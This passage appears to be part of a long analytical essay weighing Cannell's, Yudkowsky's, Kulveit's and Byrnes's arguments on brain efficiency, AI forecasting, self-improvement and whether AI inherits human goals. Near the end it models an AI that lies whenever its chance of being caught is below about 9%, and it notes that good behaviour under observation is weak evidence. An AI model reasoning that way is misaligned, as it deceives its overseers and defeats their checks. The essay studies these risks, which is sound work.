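Cannell prefers the analogue standard because a synapse, unlike a switch, in effect multiplies an incoming signal by the strength of the connection. It represents both as physical quantities that can vary continuously, and random noise limits their precision. If N particles carry a signal, their number typically varies by about √N, so a precision of one part in 256, or 8 bits, takes about 65,000 particles. At a tenth of an electronvolt each, they total roughly 6,500 electronvolts, close to Cannell's figure.

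In an earlier post, *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell also argued that more reliable computing takes more energy. At room temperature, a switch that uses 0.02 electronvolts to hold a bit is wrong 49% of the time. At 0.1 electronvolts the error rate is 1%, and reliable computing takes around 1 electronvolt. He adds the energy needed to send signals along wires, which he thinks accounts for most of the energy used in both brains and chips.

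*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a 2023 reply to Cannell, disputes each of these energy requirements. A device can put 1 electronvolt into holding a bit securely and recover most of it when erasing the bit, so reliability does not raise the minimum energy needed. Physics doesn't require multiplication to be analogue, and multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally could take less energy than erasing 16 bits. Moving information has no minimum energy requirement either, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

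Cannell answered that he had been discussing only conventional computers, which lose the energy in each bit they erase and in the wires between their parts. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020) describes an alternative, reversible computing, in which each step can be undone. Such a machine need not erase bits, so it can in principle get around the Landauer limit. Cannell pointed out that hardly anyone works on these machines and that they may never be practical at room temperature. He agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation" in future.

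The 2023 reply is right about thermodynamics, and outside experts also doubted that neurons are close to the limit. The physicist Jess Riedel was convinced that a 20-watt brain can erase at most about 10²² bits a second (Open Philanthropy, *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel*, 2020). David Wolpert expected the brain to do far less computation than that, because a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its axon (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert*, 2020). He contrasted neurons with ribosomes, which build proteins in cells and are very energy-efficient.

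None of this refutes Cannell's claim that engineers will struggle to beat the brain with the kinds of chips they know how to make now. Yudkowsky's figure is reasonable as a statement about physics, but it doesn't show how much of the gap anyone can close, or how soon.

### Bigger and faster machines

Even if Cannell is right that the brain is close to the practical limit of energy efficiency, a machine could be much larger than a brain. Habryka replied to Cannell's post that a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory. A one-gigawatt power station could supply 50 million 20-watt brains. If artificial brains needed a thousand times as much energy as natural ones, the station could still run 50,000 of them. Another commenter compared birds with jet aircraft. A bird may use less energy per mile, but a jet is faster and carries hundreds of people.

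Cannell did not deny that large machines could far surpass people, but he said that building them takes time, since training GPT-4 alone had used a noticeable fraction of Nvidia's output of its best chips. He was arguing against a scenario in which an AI rewrites its own code and becomes vastly more capable within hours or days on the chips it already has. He compared himself to someone who calculates that a particular nuclear test won't set the atmosphere on fire and doesn't need to prove that no future weapon could.

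Cannell's energy argument does not rule out even that scenario, because software can reduce the number of operations a task needs without changing the energy each operation uses. A program that reaches the same answer in a tenth as many operations is ten times as efficient on the same chip. His argument from convergence does concern software, but he concedes that it is "softer and less quantitative".

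Yudkowsky emphasises speed as well as size. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, and neuroscientists have a rule of thumb that anything the brain does at the speed of perception takes no more than about 100 sequential steps. Signals travel along nerve fibres at around a millionth of the speed of light. The brain makes up for this slowness by doing many things at once.

Yudkowsky argues that this compensation is wasteful for some tasks. One fast processor can do the work of a thousand slow ones by taking their jobs in turn, but the slow ones can't always replace it. If the task is to square a number, square the result, and so on a thousand times, each step has to wait for the one before, so extra processors don't help. He is very confident that someone who knew how could build a mind as capable as a human one with fewer operations per second than the brain uses. His argument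 is convincing for tasks that depend on long chains of steps, but it doesn't show how many fewer operations would be enough. Brains may also not waste much on vision, where most of the work can happen in parallel.

A mind that ran a thousand times faster than a person could fit a year of thought into about nine hours. It would still have to wait months for the results of a drug trial. Speed therefore helps a machine most on problems for which it already has the evidence.

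### A lifetime of training

Cannell's figures let us compare a human lifetime with the training of language models. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the computation available for training has grown about 3.6-fold a year, which amounts to about 2,200-fold over six years. The last row of the table extrapolates from GPT-3, so it does not describe any particular model.

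| Learner | Operations used in training | Amount of data |
|---|---|---|
| A person over about 30 years | 10²³ to 10²⁵ | About 10 billion tokens |
| GPT-3 (2020) | About 10²³ | About 50 human lifetimes |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Perhaps 10²⁵ | Perhaps 1,000 human lifetimes |
| A 2026 model on this trend | About 2 × 10²⁶ | Not estimated |

Developers therefore seem to have exceeded the computation in a human lifetime by a factor of 20 to 2,000. But Cannell points out that the brain still had better access to memory in 2023. Computers must fetch stored numbers as well as multiply them, and the chips that train language models can multiply hundreds or thousands of times faster than they can fetch. The brain stores its connection strengths where it uses them. Cannell estimates that a lifetime of learning involves far more memory traffic than training GPT-4 did.

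The data column looks like the opposite of Yudkowsky's story. His imaginary AI learns from three frames of video what took people centuries of science, whereas GPT-4 may have needed a thousand lifetimes of text. So far, language models have surpassed people in how much they know by reading more.

But the comparison depends on what counts as data. Cannell gets 10 billion tokens by counting a person's thoughts, at about ten tokens a second for a billion seconds. If the eyes send the brain 10 million bits a second, the person takes in 10¹⁶ bits in that time. GPT-4's 10 trillion tokens, at 16 bits each, come to about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, roughly a sixtieth as much. Most of what people see is as redundant as frame 21 of the falling apple, so neither measure is clearly right. Still, children learn to talk from far less language than GPT-4 needed.

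### What human evolution suggests

Yudkowsky told Horgan that human evolution is evidence against the view that machines will stall at about the human level because each further gain will be harder to find. A helpful mutation is likely to die out by chance unless it gives a noticeable advantage. In a standard model, a mutation that improves its carriers' reproduction by 1% has about a 2% chance of spreading through the whole population, and one that improves it by 0.01% has about a 0.02% chance. Many mutations that improved the brain did spread among our ancestors, so each must have given a noticeable advantage. Yudkowsky also notes that people did not need brains enormously larger than those of chimpanzees, and that John von Neumann, one of the twentieth century's most brilliant mathematicians, did not have an enormous head.

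This is fairly good evidence that gains were not running out on the way to the human level, but weaker evidence about what lies above it. Natural selection favors mutations that lead to more surviving children, and a small gain in intelligence can greatly increase that number if it lets someone outwit a rival. The mutations could therefore have kept spreading even if each one added less to intelligence than the last.

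Yudkowsky has two other reasons to doubt that people are near a ceiling. If progress stalled at the designers' own level, he argues, computer chess should have shown diminishing returns once programs passed the best human players, and it did not. But chess is a narrow task with exact rules, in which a program can generate unlimited evidence by playing against itself. He also suggests that humans are roughly the least intelligent creatures that could build a computer, because a less intelligent species that could do so would have built one first. That argument explains why our level need not be special, but it gives no estimate of how much higher a mind could go.

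### Forecasts based on the brain

If the brain is a guide to what machines can do, it might also help predict when they will do it. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated from the retina that the brain performs about 10¹³ operations a second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010 and strong AI to arrive with them. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but strong AI did not appear.

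In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, produced a much more elaborate forecast. She used several quantities from biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the world. These included the computation done by a human brain and the roughly 10⁴⁵ operations done by the brains of every animal in evolutionary history. She then projected how fast the available computation would grow and how fast better algorithms would reduce the amount needed. According to *Biological Anchors*, an earlier post on Astral Codex Ten, she estimated the chance of such an AI at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

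Yudkowsky wrote his 2021 essay to dismiss this whole approach. He argues that the date AI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of knowledge. He thinks forecasters can graph the first but not the other two. He points out that the brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He thinks counting operations is no better, because a brain and an AI will use their operations in completely different ways.

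Yudkowsky also tested Cotra's assumptions against the past. She had estimated that better algorithms halve the necessary computation every two or three years. If so, engineers limited to methods from before 2017 should have been able to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with only about twice the computation. He found this implausible, and said that researchers would reach human-level AI by some route that her report did not consider.

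*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* checks the forecast against later data. Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computation would become. Her large mistake was expecting the efficiency of algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, when it improved by about 200%, tripling each year. Her main source was a study of how far better methods had reduced the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program. Later research found that progress is slower on easy tasks like that one than at the frontier of AI.

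Cotra's assumptions, which included smaller errors in the same direction, implied that effective computation for training would grow 3.6-fold a year, counting both better algorithms and more chips. It actually grew about 10.7-fold a year. Over six years, the assumed rate multiplies effective computation by about 2,200, and the actual rate by about 1.5 million. When the analyst John Crox put the measured rates into a later version of the model, the predicted date for human-level AI moved to 2030.

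Yudkowsky was right that the forecast was too late and to distrust its treatment of algorithms. But he expected a change of method too large for any such model to account for, and the 2026 post finds no change of that kind. Correcting one number fixed most of the forecast, though a faulty number is easier to find in hindsight. Nobody knows yet whether 2030 is right either.

The faster progress in algorithms also weakens Cannell's case that little room remains for better software. Tripling every year for six years gives a gain of about 730 times. If researchers already had methods as good as the brain's in 2020, such a gain should have been very hard to find. Cannell could answer that researchers were still catching up with the brain, which learns language from far less text. The 730-fold gain is nearly as large as the thousandfold improvement used earlier to illustrate Byrnes's sudden jump,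 but it came in many steps.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

The 2026 post identifies one break in the trend since 2020. The length of the tasks that models could handle began to grow faster after developers introduced test-time compute around 2024, which lets a model do more computation before it answers. This fits the part of Yudkowsky's argument about time to think. Given the same training data and the same question, a model does better because it spends longer computing its answer.

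METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take people. When the post was written, models could do most tasks that take people seconds, were moving through those that take hours, and were about to reach those that take a day. AI Futures, a forecasting group, guessed that AI would need to handle tasks of a few weeks to a few months before it could seriously improve itself. Going from a working day of 8 hours to a working month of about 170 hours takes between four and five doublings, or about a year and a half if each doubling takes four months. The post warns that METR's numbers don't translate perfectly into real work, so the true threshold could be well above or below that guess.

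According to the post, the use of AI to speed up AI research had "barely begun to have effects". If so, human researchers produced most of the threefold yearly gain in algorithms, and any speedup from AI would add to it. In 2023 Tom Davidson had added this possibility to Cotra's model, which moved its middle estimate from 2053 to 2043, even with the low figure for algorithms.

Past gains don't show whether self-improvement would accelerate or fizzle out. Yudkowsky's test is whether each improvement makes the next one larger, but we know only the total progress made by growing companies with more chips every year. Those chips may matter as much as the ideas. Researchers usually find out whether a new training method works by training a model with it, so an AI that had such ideas a thousand times faster would still need chips to test them.

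## Do Bayesian models of minds tell us what an AI will want?

Decision theorists usually represent an agent's beliefs as probabilities and its goals as a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number. Bayes' rule governs the probabilities but not the utilities. If beliefs and goals are separate in this way, even a perfect theory of how an AI reasons would not reveal what it will try to achieve.

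### Shared beliefs, opposite choices

Yudkowsky's essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* illustrates the division with someone whose sister has pneumonia. Her brother, say, thinks she has a 90% chance of surviving with penicillin and a 30% chance without it. He gives her survival a utility of 1 and her death a utility of 0. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

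expected utility = sum over outcomes of P(outcome given action) × utility(outcome)

Giving penicillin scores 0.9 and withholding it scores 0.3, so he gives it.

Suppose a cousin will inherit the sister's money and wants her dead. He agrees with the brother about every probability, but he gives her death a utility of 1 and her survival a utility of 0. Then both men learn that she has a severe allergy, which cuts her chance of surviving with penicillin to 20%.

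| | Brother: give | Brother: withhold | Cousin: give | Cousin: withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| After the news | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The news reverses both men's choices, but they still disagree about what to do. Better information has only helped each man get what he wants. In Yudkowsky's terms, penicillin has instrumental value for the brother because he wants it only for its effects, while his sister's life has terminal value because he wants it for its own sake. Evidence changes instrumental values but not the utility function. *Expected Utility Maximization*, an essay on a website about utilitarianism, notes that the rule leads to a form of utilitarianism if utility measures everyone's welfare, but also works with other values.

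Yudkowsky admits that this scheme is not an efficient way to make real decisions. He also thinks the human mind keeps track of its goals in an ad hoc way that blurs means and ends.

### The space of possible minds

If any goal can go with any level of reasoning ability, the range of possible minds is enormous. In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky pictures humanity as a tiny dot in that range, because all people share the same brain architecture. He writes that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia. About two to the power of a trillion minds could be specified in a trillion bits or fewer, so any claim about what all minds do has at least that many chances to be false. He warns readers not to predict an AI's behaviour by imagining what they would do in its place.

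On this view, an AI that reasons better than people will pursue its goals more effectively, but its reasoning won't give it human goals. Yudkowsky told Horgan that he would be wrong if "moral internalism" were true, because all sufficiently advanced AIs would then be "inevitably nice". Moral internalism is roughly the view that nobody can fully understand what is right without being moved to do it. The cousin seems to be a counterexample, since he could know that letting the sister die is wrong and not care. An internalist would answer that he doesn't truly understand it. We can't settle that argument with the expected-utility formula, but it hardly matters for safety, because a cousin who can predict everyone's moral judgements and still lets her die is dangerous whether or not he truly understands that it is wrong.

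The argument from the number of possible minds is weaker than it looks. One commenter accepted that the space of possible minds is very large but objected to the comparison with petunias, which Yudkowsky supports by pointing out that animals and plants share an enzyme. The commenter replied that every document in English contains the word "the", which doesn't make *Hamlet* similar to a restaurant menu.

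A more serious problem is that counting possible minds does not show which ones engineers will build. A reader of *[SEQ RERUN] The Design Space of Minds in General* (MinibearRex, 2012) asked about the much smaller set of AIs that people could invent in the near future. Suppose there are a million possible designs and ten of them have humanlike goals. If an engineer picked a design at random, the chance that it had humanlike goals would be 1 in 100,000. If the training method made each of those ten designs 100,000 times as likely as each of the others, the chance would be about 50%. A forecast therefore needs a prior over the minds that training produces.

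Yudkowsky advises against saying either that all minds do something or that none do, and this warning also applies to pessimists. In the interview, he made the more limited claim that outcomes are "not good by default" and that making them good would take hard work.

### Preferences written as expectations

Active inference seems to remove the distinction between beliefs and goals. According to LessWrong's *Predictive Processing* page, perception lowers variational free energy, while action lowers expected free energy, a related quantity the agent calculates for each possible plan. Instead of a utility function, the agent has a probability distribution over outcomes, C, which gives high probability to the outcomes it prefers.

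One part of expected free energy is risk, the divergence between the outcomes the agent predicts and the outcomes it prefers:

risk of a plan = sum over outcomes of P(outcome given plan) × log₂ [ P(outcome given plan) / C(outcome) ]

The other part is ambiguity, which measures how uncertain the agent's observations would be even if it knew the true state of the world. In the penicillin example the ambiguity is zero, because everyone will see whether the sister lives. Suppose the brother's C gives her survival 99% and her death 1%, and the cousin's C is the reverse. Before they learn of the allergy, the risks are:

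| | Giving penicillin | Withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| Brother | 0.21 bits | 3.77 bits |
| Cousin | 5.51 bits | 1.12 bits |

Each man chooses the plan with the lower risk, so they act as before. The brother thinks his sister has only a 90% chance of surviving even with penicillin, so his 99% is not a forecast. He still has one distribution for what he believes will happen and another for what he wants to happen, and the two have to respond differently to evidence. If bad news about her health lowered C as well as the forecast, his desire for her to live would weaken as her death became more likely.

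Active inference does change the rule for choosing between plans, however. Expanding the logarithm gives

risk = − (average of log₂ C) − (entropy of the predicted outcomes)

If log₂ C is the agent's utility, lowering the risk means raising expected utility plus a bonus for outcomes that are hard to predict. Suppose C gives survival a probability of only 75%. A treatment that saves the sister 75% of the time then has a risk of zero, while one that is certain to save her has a risk of 0.42 bits. An agent that minimised risk would therefore choose the worse treatment, even though the better one has higher expected utility. The bonus matters less when preferences are strong, because with two outcomes it can't exceed 1 bit, whereas if C favours survival 99 to 1, the outcomes differ by 6.6 bits of utility.

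It also matters that preferences in active inference are usually about observations. A brother who only wanted to see reports of his sister's recovery might be satisfied with forged ones. Yudkowsky insists that a goal can be about the world itself. A mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck wants him to live, even though she won't be alive to know that he did. Someone building an AI on active inference could define C over states of the world, but would have to choose to do so.

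So active inference mostly renames the division. Its own defenders cite the complete class theorem, which they take to show that for any pattern of choices and any loss function, some set of priors makes those choices optimal. If so, we could infer nothing about an AI's behaviour from knowing that it is Bayes-optimal unless we also knew its priors, which would include its goals.

### Kulveit's mixture of goals and beliefs

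Goals and beliefs could still be intertwined in real brains, as Jan Kulveit, who studies systems of people and AIs, argued in *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* (2018). His best guess was that some part of the mind tracks a variable such as hunger or social status, "predicts" a desirable level, and signals an error until the person acts. But a desire for status affects behaviour only through an elaborate model of what other people think. An AI that tried to learn people's goals by watching them would therefore have great difficulty separating their goals from their beliefs.

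His starkest example is a person whose model of the world strongly predicts failure and suffering, and who acts in ways that bring them about. Suppose a student expects to fail an exam with 90% probability, and this expectation also serves as C. If he doesn't revise, his chance of failing is 90%, which matches C, so the risk is zero. Revising would cut that chance to 20% but raise the risk to about 2 bits. So he doesn't revise, although it would be odd to say he wants to fail.

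A commenter agreed with Kulveit that it is hard to work out people's values from their behaviour but denied that predictive processing makes this any harder. At least one version of active inference reproduces expected-utility planning exactly. Expected utility theory has a similar difficulty, because different combinations of beliefs and costs can lead to the same choice, as with the two models of the woman judging an apple's width.

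The same commenter offered another explanation for people who make their own predictions come true, which is that members of a social species benefit from being seen to be right. One test would be to give a non-social animal false feedback during a task, then correct the feedback and see whether the animal moves back to where it had believed it was. The commenter conceded that the results would be hard to interpret. The commenter also objected that a mind that disliked surprise would avoid novelty, while people often seek it. This objection works against simple versions of the theory, but expected free energy also rewards plans that yield information.

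Kulveit gave a 60% chance that active inference is a basic design principle of the mind, but only a 10% chance that Friston's account fully explains where goals come from. To explain the rest, he added "special priors", such as the expectation of not being hungry. This restores most of the division between beliefs and goals, because an expectation that stays fixed whatever the evidence, and that drives action until it comes true, is effectively a goal.

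Kulveit's other idea is that the mind is a collection of simpler agents, which may each have a utility function even if the whole person does not. Suppose three parts of someone's mind vote on what to have after dinner:

| Part of the mind | Favourite | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger | Cake | Apple | Nothing |
| Health | Apple | Nothing | Cake |
| Thrift | Nothing | Cake | Apple |

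Cake beats an apple by two votes to one, an apple beats having nothing, and having nothing beats cake. No utility function can represent these choices, because they form a cycle and each option would need a higher utility than the one it beats. The result also depends on the order of the questions. Someone who first chooses between cake and an apple, and then between the winner and having nothing, ends up with nothing. If she first chooses between an apple and having nothing, she ends up with cake. Kulveit worries that an AI could exploit this by choosing its questions carefully. The commenter was more optimistic and thought that serving a group of agents would not be too hard if there were a fair way to settle their differences.

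Kulveit also suggests that if an AI learned this jumble of motives from people and its developers then trained it to act more consistently, one part might take control and eliminate the others. He has since applied active inference to language models in a paper he discusses with Filan in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024).

### Does training on human text produce human goals?

Cannell thinks language models have made Yudkowsky's picture obsolete. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* he compares their training to distillation, in which engineers use the inputs and outputs of other networks to train one to behave like them. Human writing is part of the output of human brains, so a model that learns to predict it partly copies human minds. Cannell says this is why language models can write poems but struggle to multiply large numbers, and why they respond to flattery. He concludes that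 "the width of mindspace is completely irrelevant."

This is a good answer to the argument from counting, because it supplies the missing prior over the minds that training produces. But human writing contains many different goals. Suppose swindlers wrote 10% of the emails in a model's training data, and a certain opening line is 36 times as common in their emails as in honest ones. After that opening, the odds that the writer is a swindler are

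1/9 × 36 = 4

or 80%. A model that predicts well should usually continue such an email as a swindler would. It has learned the goals of swindlers and honest people alike as facts that help it predict text. A commenter on Cannell's post made a similar point, that being able to express human values is "a capability, not a constraint". The commenter cited jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to behave in ways its developers tried to prevent.

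Yudkowsky had made a related argument weeks earlier in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). An actress can predict and perform someone's mistakes without being prone to them herself. Some text is also harder to predict than to write. Anyone can multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the primes, but a model would have to factor the product to predict the primes. Yudkowsky concluded that it would be surprising if the models ended up thinking as people do. His essay is more about ways of thinking than goals, but the comparison with an actress extends to goals, since she can play a murderer without wanting to kill anyone.

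Several readers thought Yudkowsky's conclusion went beyond his argument. The difficulty of the training task shows that prediction can reward abilities beyond the human level, but it doesn't show what develops inside the network. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, makes a similar objection to people who dismiss AIs as mere predictors. Describing an AI as predicting the next token is like describing a person as predicting the next piece of sensory input. People still have goals, so calling a system a predictor doesn't settle what its goals are.

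*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) lists several ways a language model might work internally. It could be a loose collection of rules of thumb, a simulator that picks which human to imitate, or an agent that tries to maximise its predictive accuracy over the long run. All of these might predict ordinary text equally well. But the agent, unlike a collection of rules of thumb, could have a reason to make the world more predictable, for example by steering people towards simpler writing.

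Cannell concedes that distillation "does not strongly entail" that AI will share human goals by default. He claims only that it defeats Yudkowsky's argument that AI will not share them by default. It does seem to defeat the argument from the number of possible minds, but the worry about prediction does not depend on how many minds are possible.

### Byrnes on innate social drives

Byrnes accepts part of Cannell's case. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he argues that language models get nearly all their abilities by imitating people, and that they are not ruthless by default because the people they imitate are not. He rejects Yudkowsky's more pessimistic view of these models, but he expects superintelligence to work differently.

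Byrnes thinks people do not become kind through the sort of imitation that language models use. A language model can output the token it predicts, but a person's predictions don't turn directly into actions. Someone who predicts what a friend will say is predicting a sound, and to say it herself she has to send the right commands to her larynx. He thinks people choose actions largely by planning and by learning from reward, and that evolution made them less ruthless by giving them social instincts, which the parts of the brain that learn from scratch do not supply. A machine that copied only the brain's learning algorithm could find out exactly what hurts people and have no reason to avoid hurting them.

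Adding a simple reward for good behaviour may not be enough. Byrnes argues that planning and reward-driven learning turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". Suppose an AI gains 1 point from a successful lie and loses 10 whenever someone catches it lying. If the chance of being caught is p, the average payoff is

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 10 = 1 − 11p

Lying is worthwhile whenever p, the chance of being caught, is below 1/11, or about 9%. An AI that is bad at estimating p might avoid lying to be safe, while one that estimates it better could tell which lies would succeed. Someone who dislikes lying itself would find every lie unpleasant, even if it went undetected. Byrnes says that nobody yet knows how to give an AI the equivalent of human social instincts.

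He argues that language models won't escape the problem as they improve. He imagines sealing millions of them in a virtual world for thousands of years and asks whether they would invent new sciences, as people have done. They would need a way to tell good ideas from bad ones, and he thinks it would have to select ideas for their results. This selection would gradually erase what the models had learned from human text.

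One reader pointed out that people in the same box would also judge ideas by their results, but their social instincts would keep them from becoming ruthless. A model that imitated people well enough might also judge ideas this way without becoming ruthless. The reader added that reinforcement learning, which rewards language models for good results, makes up a growing share of their training. This weakens Byrnes's claim that language models' abilities come almost entirely from imitation, and makes it more urgent to know whether motives learned from human text survive such training.

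Byrnes's essay offers arguments about this but no measurements. He cites researchers' experience with earlier reward-driven systems, which often found unwanted ways to score well, and he accepts that current language models are no evidence either way about the superintelligence he fears. Good behaviour under observation is weak evidence even about current models. If testers are sure to catch any lie, an AI that values honesty will tell the truth, and so will one that only wants to avoid being caught, so the likelihood ratio for truthful answers is about 1. A more informative experiment would give models increasing amounts of reinforcement learning and measure how often they lie when they have good reason to think nobody will find out.
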